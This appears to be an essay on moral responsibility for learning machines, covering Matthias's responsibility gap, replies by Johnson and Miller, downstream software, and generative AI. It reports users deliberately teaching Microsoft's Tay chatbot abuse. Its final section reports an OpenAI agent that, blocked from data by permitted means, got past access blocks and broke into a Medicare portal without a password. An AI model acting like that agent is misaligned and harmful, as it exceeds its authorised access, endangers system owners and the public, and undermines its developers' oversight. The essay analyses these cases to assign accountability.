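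Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this sort because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but blame does not require certainty about what will happen. A drunk driver who runs somebody over is to blame even though he did not know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anybody. It is enough that he could foresee this kind of harm and had no good reason to risk it. If "foreseeable effects" in the Rules means foreseeable kinds of effect, which is the more sensible reading, Matthias's elevator and robot pet do not show a responsibility gap.

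### Deciding to release it

Johnson, who had written one of the 2008 papers with Miller, answered Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014). Johnson separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. People can decide to use a machine that nobody can understand or control without also deciding that nobody has to answer for what it does. A city could license learning elevators, for instance, on condition that the manufacturer explains every failure and pays for it.

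Johnson sees accountability as a relationship in which people can question and judge someone who owes them an explanation. People create such relationships through laws, job descriptions and professional codes, and these relationships still hold when a machine is complicated. She also thinks Matthias treats technology as though it developed by itself, when funders, regulators, engineers and the public all influence what companies build and could insist on machines that people can control.

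Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, put the conclusion more bluntly. If nobody is responsible for artificial agents in the future, it will be because people chose to trust learning algorithms and to stop holding anyone responsible for them. Johnson and Noorman make four recommendations:

- Treat an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system and not just as a piece of software.
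- Settle questions of responsibility early in its development.
- State precisely what "autonomous" means in each case.
- Build up practices that tell people what they will have to answer for.

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (*Technology and Society*, 2017) explains these points further. A drone that can land itself on an aircraft carrier is "autonomous" in one sense, but landing is very different from choosing its own targets. A car company that wants to know who was at fault in a crash should build in a recorder before it sells the car. When a hospital buys a robot that finds its own way round the wards, the engineers have to test it, the purchasing staff have to check that it fits the hospital's procedures, and the hospital has to train the people who operate the robot.

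This is good advice, but it does not fully answer Matthias. He asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone, and a practice of holding people responsible can be unfair, as it would be if a village always blamed the eldest son for fires. Johnson mentions strict liability, under which a person or company can owe compensation for harm they did not control. This counts against Matthias, who usually treats moral and legal responsibility together, but it shows only that somebody can fairly be made to pay. Johnson's reason for keeping humans responsible is that it pushes developers to make their machines safe. That justifies demanding answers from developers, but does not show that they deserve blame.

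The stronger part of the reply concerns the decision to release the machine. A developer may not control what it learns later, but she controls whether it is released, what it can do after that, and whether anyone is watching it. Like the WikiLeaks volunteers, she gives up control knowingly. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, though he adds that there might not have been a safe alternative. He is right to call the manufacturer's responsibility for the sale "a different point", but Miller's side relies on that point.

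### Microsoft's chatbot

Miller and his usual co-authors made this argument about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to pick up human habits of speech by talking to people on Twitter. Some users set out to teach it abuse, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours. Peter Lee of Microsoft said that the company had built in filters and tested Tay under various conditions, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility.

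Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reply that any software that learns from the public has this vulnerability. Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular attack, but it should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen. They adapt the legal maxim about ignorance of the law: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Matthias argues that unpredictability excuses the developer, but they treat it as a known danger that gives her "an additional burden of care".

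They explain why the burden is greater than for ordinary software. An ordinary program's code stays the same after release until somebody changes it, and there are usually people who understand it well enough to trace and correct an error. A neural network that learns in use keeps changing, and its developers may not know which part of it produced a bad answer or how to fix it quickly. Because problems are harder to correct after release, the developers should do more beforehand.

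Miller and colleagues say lawmakers should protect the public from such software, perhaps with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They say developers should control what the software learns from at first, be frank about what they do not know, and test for longer and add more safeguards than they would for other programs. Microsoft, for example, could have had people check Tay's messages before anyone else saw them. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding. Another company, Candid, used learning software to judge whether people's posts were offensive, so the software could learn about human conversation without sending the public any messages of its own.

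The users who taught Tay to be abusive also bear some responsibility. Coeckelbergh mentions an analysis in which the designers, the developers and those who decided to deploy the bot are mainly to blame, and he is not sure why the users should be much less responsible. Under Rule 3 the users are responsible for what they knowingly did with Tay, and under Rule 2 this does not reduce Microsoft's responsibility.

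But Tay was an easy case. Microsoft could easily have foreseen that strangers on Twitter would try to make a chatbot say something vile, and an inexpensive safeguard was available. "Expect the unexpected" is less useful as a general principle, because it does not tell a developer what to guard against. And if it made her blameworthy for everything her program did, there would be no point in limiting responsibility to foreseeable effects, as Rules 1 and 2 do.

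### When the release was justified

Matthias's remaining example is the hardest for Miller's side, although it has less to do with learning than the others. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and as a result it sometimes diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient. They know this and release it anyway because the alternative is no diagnosis at all.

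If they are right about that, releasing the program was not wrong, and the release is not a reason to blame them for a false alarm. But they and the clinic still have duties to the patient. They should tell her that the program makes this mistake, and the clinic should try to arrange a second opinion before any operation. If they do all this, she is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it is hard to see whom she could fairly resent.

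A system can also cause a kind of harm that nobody thought of. Suppose the elevator company tests its system for a year, limits the waiting time and warns its customers that the system will go on learning. In one building, the system learns to send an empty car to the twelfth floor at nine every evening, because one woman works late there. A man who has been following her sees the indicator in the lobby, works out where she is and assaults her. The company knew that its elevators would behave in ways it could not predict, but it would be harsh to blame it for the assault. If it had released the system after a weekend of testing, it would be to blame for recklessness, but it is doubtful that the assault would be its fault even then, because a longer test might not have revealed the danger.

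The responsibility gap remains only for harms that are nobody's fault. Knowing that a machine is unpredictable can make it wrong to release it, but does not make the developer blameworthy for every harm that follows. Ordinary machines can also cause losses for which nobody is to blame. Matthias says that if a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make these accidents more common, which is a reason to arrange compensation in advance.

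The gap also shrinks with experience. The elevator company could not reasonably have foreseen the first assault, but once it learns of that assault, it can foresee a second. Under Rule 2, it is then responsible for what its elevators reveal about their users, including elevators it installed years ago.

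## Responsibility after release: reused software, generative AI and agents

The elevator company at least knew which buildings its elevators were in, but many programmers know much less about where their work ends up. They publish code that does one small job, strangers build it into products, and other strangers use those products for their own purposes. Downstream use is the use that other people make of software after its developers have released it. When it leads to harm, somebody has to decide how far back to look for the people responsible.

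### How far back to look

*On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) starts from a method Floridi published in 2016 for tracing responsibility when many people cause a harm together, often through actions that are harmless on their own. An investigator draws everyone involved as a network and traces responsibility back from the harm to each of them. The tracing stops at anything that existed before those people began, such as a software library they had bought, because the method treats it as a fixed input.

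Wolf and colleagues call this the Fixed History Model, and they add a Chained History Model in which the tracing can continue to the people who made the input. For example, Facebook gave outside companies an interface for collecting data about its users. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used it and then tried to influence people in an election. An investigator following the Fixed History Model would look only at Cambridge Analytica, while one following the Chained History Model would also ask who at Facebook designed the interface and why Facebook gave sensitive data to a company it apparently did not know well enough to trust.

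Five features of the software help her choose between the two:

- Closeness to the hardware: the authors of low-level software, such as a printer driver, bear little responsibility for its downstream use. They resemble a seller of paint, who is not to blame for a racist sign because the same paint could have said "Welcome Home".
- Risk: the riskier the software, the more responsibility its developers bear.
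- Sensitivity of data: developers bear more responsibility for software that handles faces or private messages than for a calculator.
- Control over or knowledge of future users: the more of it developers have, the less responsibility they bear.
- General or special purpose: developers bear less responsibility for general-purpose software and more for software with one specific use.

The fourth feature is surprising, because people usually bear more responsibility for what they control. Wolf and colleagues explain it with a professor who writes a program to show a cybersecurity class how a recent attack worked. If she keeps the program within the class, she prevents most of the harm it could do, but if she posts it on an open website, anyone can use it. They also use a fictional case from Gotterbarn and Miller's 2009 article, in which a company sells a device that sees through walls, but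 only to American police forces and the military. The company then plans to sell, on the open market, a jammer that makes the device show people several metres from where they are. Police who rely on the device might then shoot a bystander, and the company cannot control who buys the jammer.

But control reduces a developer's responsibility only if she uses it well. If the company sold its device only to one secret police force, it would know exactly who its users were, and that knowledge would make it more to blame. Wolf and colleagues would presumably agree, since they say Facebook should have known Cambridge Analytica well. The fourth feature makes more sense as a measure of the precautions a developer has taken.

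### A sorting library and a language model

Suppose a programmer publishes a list-sorting library and a company publishes a language model that anyone can download and run. The five features apply to them roughly as follows.

| Feature | Sorting library | Openly released language model |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Some way from it: slightly more responsibility | Far from it: more responsibility |
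| Risk | Very low, because every list has a correct order: less | High, because nobody can fully predict its answers: more |
| Sensitivity of data | Treats patients' names and football scores alike: less | Learned from text whose biases can harm people: more |
| Control over users | None: more | None: more |
| Purpose | General: less | General: less |

The sorting library and the language model differ mostly in risk and data. They are similar in control and purpose, since both are open to anyone and have countless uses. If a hospital uses the library to sort its patients by age and treats the youngest first, the programmer who wrote it is not to blame, because the library did what she promised and the hospital chose the policy. If a clinic builds an advice service on the language model and the service recommends a dangerous dose, the clinic is to blame for not testing it. But the investigator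 should also ask what the company that released the model knew about the model's medical answers and what it told the people who downloaded it.

The comparison assumes that the library works. If it drops every thousandth name, that is an ordinary defect, and the programmer is responsible for it however general the library's purpose.

The features can also conflict, and Wolf and colleagues give them no weights and say they are not a checklist. *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, a 2020 sequel by Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller, discusses face-recognition software developed for medicine that the police later adopted. The software's general purpose suggests that its developers bear little responsibility, while its riskiness and their lack of control suggest the opposite. Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller concede that these indications conflict and leave the matter to "additional means",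 so two careful investigators could reach different verdicts. Even when investigators agree on the Chained History Model, they have agreed only that the developers are candidates for blame, and still have to decide how much each deserves.

If one library becomes part of a second, and the second part of a third, the first library's author can predict less and less about the eventual users. Wolf and colleagues conclude that she may bear little or no responsibility. This is compatible with Rule 2 if her share shrinks because she can foresee less, and not simply because more people are involved. But if she knows that her library leaks passwords, she remains responsible for the leaks however many layers of software are built on it.

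The 2020 sequel also proposes "software provenance", a practical measure in which developers would record who wrote each component and when they revised it, so that automated tools could trace responsibility through a large system. These records would help with the problem of many hands, mainly by identifying who wrote a faulty component. They would not show whether that person could have known what a hospital would do with it.

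If developers promptly release a reliable fix and a hospital does not install it, Wolf and colleagues hold the hospital responsible for harm the fix would have prevented. If the developers' fixes are late or regularly break the hospital's other systems, the developers share the responsibility.

### When the software is AI

In *When AI Moves Downstream* (2023), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf named their scheme the Software Responsibility Attribution System and applied it to AI. They set aside closeness to the hardware as a factor because AI does not manage hardware. They thought that risk, data and lack of control increased AI developers' responsibility and that only general purpose reduced it. For large language models, they preferred the Chained History Model.

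They also changed what counts as sensitive data. A language model's training text may contain nothing private and still do harm as a whole. The text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came largely from websites whose American users were mostly men aged 18 to 29. A hiring tool built on such a model could reproduce those men's prejudices, even though the company that built the tool didn't choose them. Grodzinsky and colleagues draw on Emily Bender and her co-authors for the idea that choosing training data is "a sort of programming". This is a useful reply to Matthias, who thought that programmers of learning machines had stopped being coders. These programmers may write fewer rules, but they still choose what the machine learns from and can answer for that choice.

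A second change concerns the kind of responsibility involved. In 2022 Goetze compared programmers to parents, who may feel ashamed of what their child has done, and owe others an account of it, without being to blame. He called this "vicarious responsibility". Grodzinsky and colleagues accept it for some cases, such as a contributor to open-source machine-learning software that somebody else puts to a clearly harmful use. They do not accept it for a person who writes software to take over heart pacemakers without permission, if somebody else uses it to kill, or for developers of learning software who did too little to anticipate and reduce its risks. The idea improves on a choice between two models. It also fits the designers of Matthias's cancer program when the program raises a false alarm.

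Grodzinsky and colleagues considered adding the software's licence as a sixth feature, but left it out because the feature about control already covers it. Widder and colleagues had interviewed developers of an open-source program for making deepfakes, which are faked recordings of real people. Some said their licence, the GNU General Public License, prevented them from controlling what others did with the program. But they had chosen to make the program open source, and Grodzinsky and colleagues think their lack of control increases their responsibility. Other developers said somebody else would have built the program if they had not. That is a poor excuse, because people are responsible for what they do even if someone else would have done the same.

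Companies that use open-source software can shift blame in the other direction. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that a bug in an open-source library had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. He wrote that "we feel awful about this", which Grodzinsky and colleagues take to mean that OpenAI felt awful but was not responsible. This reading is a little harsh, since he also called the problem a significant issue in ChatGPT. But they are right that the bug's origin does not excuse OpenAI, which chose the library and ran its users' private data through it.

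The developers of a general-purpose model have a better excuse. If people use the model for a huge number of purposes, nobody can examine each one, and it seems unfair to make the developers answer for uses they have never heard of. The programmers who wrote the sorting library could say the same, and in their case it was convincing.

However, the developers can learn a lot about their model without knowing how it will be used. If it invents court cases, it will probably do so for lawyers, students and journalists alike, and the developers can discover this before release. They should answer for faults that the model carries into every product. They are much less responsible if a swindler uses it to write a polite letter to a widow, because any competent writing tool could have produced the letter. But Wolf and colleagues say that a spray paint manufacturer might bear some responsibility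 if its paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and it did nothing to discourage this.

The cases in between have no definite verdict. Suppose criminals use the model to write thousands of fraudulent emails, each tailored to its victim. The developers knew somebody would do this, but they could not remove the ability without making the model worse at writing ordinary letters. Whether they are to blame depends on how much harm they could have prevented, what they would have had to give up to prevent it, and how much good the model does. The five features do not cover the last two questions. An openly released model is an especially difficult case because its developers cannot take it back.

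### Trusting an agent and the people behind it

*Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust* (Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller, 2024) considers responsibility from the perspective of the person who relies on an artificial agent. It treats trust as a decision to delegate something important to somebody or something else. Wolf and colleagues had earlier classified cases of trust by whether each party was human or artificial, assuming that each could tell what the other was. Generative AI undermined this assumption. For example, an employee of a multinational company sent $25 million after a video call in which everybody else was a deepfake. Wolf and colleagues therefore added a category for cases where it is unknown whether a party is human or artificial.

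Wolf and colleagues also added the developers and the training data to every relation in which somebody trusts an artificial agent. The training data are optional because not every agent learns from data, but the developers are always included because "there is always human agency" behind an agent's existence and design. They count as developers both the people who clean and label the data and the people who build the agent into a sociotechnical system.

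For example, a patient might ask a hospital's chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. On this analysis, she is trusting the company that trained the chatbot, the hospital that put it on its website and the text it learned from, as well as the chatbot itself, though she may not realize it. If the answer makes her ill, she has people to complain to.

The fact that people are behind every agent shows only that they helped to cause what it does. A paper mill made the paper for every forged banknote, but the mill is not usually to blame. Wolf and colleagues say that the victim of a deepfake is trusting the developer without realising it. This claim is strained in the $25 million case, where the employee would surely have said that he was trusting his colleagues. If "developer" includes the fraudsters who put the fake call together, he was relying on them without knowing it, and they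 are the first people to blame. The makers of the software they used are a separate case, to which the questions about downstream use apply.

Miller has since published *Algorithms as Defendants?* (2024) with Jeffrey Voas, and a chapter on algorithmic accountability in Verdicchio's *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines* (2025). That volume is about Deborah Johnson's work and takes its lead from her writing on the subject. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson argues that public discussion has focused too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity. She treats accountability as a social practice, much as she did in her reply to Matthias. On that view, publishing the formula for a risk score would not be enough unless somebody also had to answer for the score.

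*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes accountability frameworks, in which institutions use rules to encourage or punish conduct, from everyday praise and blame. A company can therefore be at fault even when no institution can demand an answer from it.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions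 without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training an internal model without the safeguards it applies to its public models.

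OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at the United Nations later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that he criticised OpenAI's response. The company apologised for the breach and its handling of the incident.

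The Rules are sixteen years older than this agent, and this application of them is not Miller's. The case is simpler than most downstream cases in one respect, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, and no customer had modified it or put it to an unexpected use. OpenAI could say that it had never released the agent, but the agent could reach other people's computers, which was what mattered for Services Australia. Rule 1 covers people who develop an artifact as well as those who deploy it.

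It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have foreseen the breach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls it "a new kind of cyber incident". Probably nobody at the company expected an agent to break into this portal, but OpenAI could have foreseen that an agent unable to get data by permitted means might try others. The safeguards on its public models suggest that the company knew of dangers of roughly this kind, though the evidence is not conclusive, because some of those safeguards presumably protect against malicious users. Still, Miller and his co-authors argued after Tay that unpredictable software requires extra care, and here the version still in training had less protection than the finished products. OpenAI could have let it practise on copies of websites, or blocked it from doing more than reading public pages.

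It is less clear who the user was. There were billions of runs to review, so perhaps no employee ever read this task. In that case, the people who set up the training come closest to being knowing users under Rule 3, and they are responsible for sending agents onto the live internet. If an employee did type the request, she asked for research on medical spending, not for a break-in, and she would deserve little blame unless she knew how weak the safeguards were.

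Services Australia also bears some responsibility, because it deployed a portal with a serious flaw. How much it bears depends on whether reasonable testing would have found the flaw. Under Rule 2, this does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility.

The Rules deal less well with the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email after recording the breach. Rule 5 forbids developers to deceive users, but Services Australia was not a user of the agent, and a late warning is not necessarily deceptive. The best argument against the delay comes from Rule 1, because OpenAI could foresee that somebody with worse intentions might find the flaw while it remained open. A sixth rule, requiring people to warn anyone their artifact has harmed or endangered, would cover the case more directly.

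In its apology, OpenAI said that it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how developers should identify and disclose such incidents. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. These steps may create an accountability framework where there was hardly one before, but they do not settle who was to blame in June. OpenAI apologised as a company, but the Rules are about people, and judging any of its employees would depend on who decided to give the agent internet access without the usual safeguards, who knew about the decision and who could have stopped it. Records of software provenance would have to include decisions like these, as well as who wrote the code.
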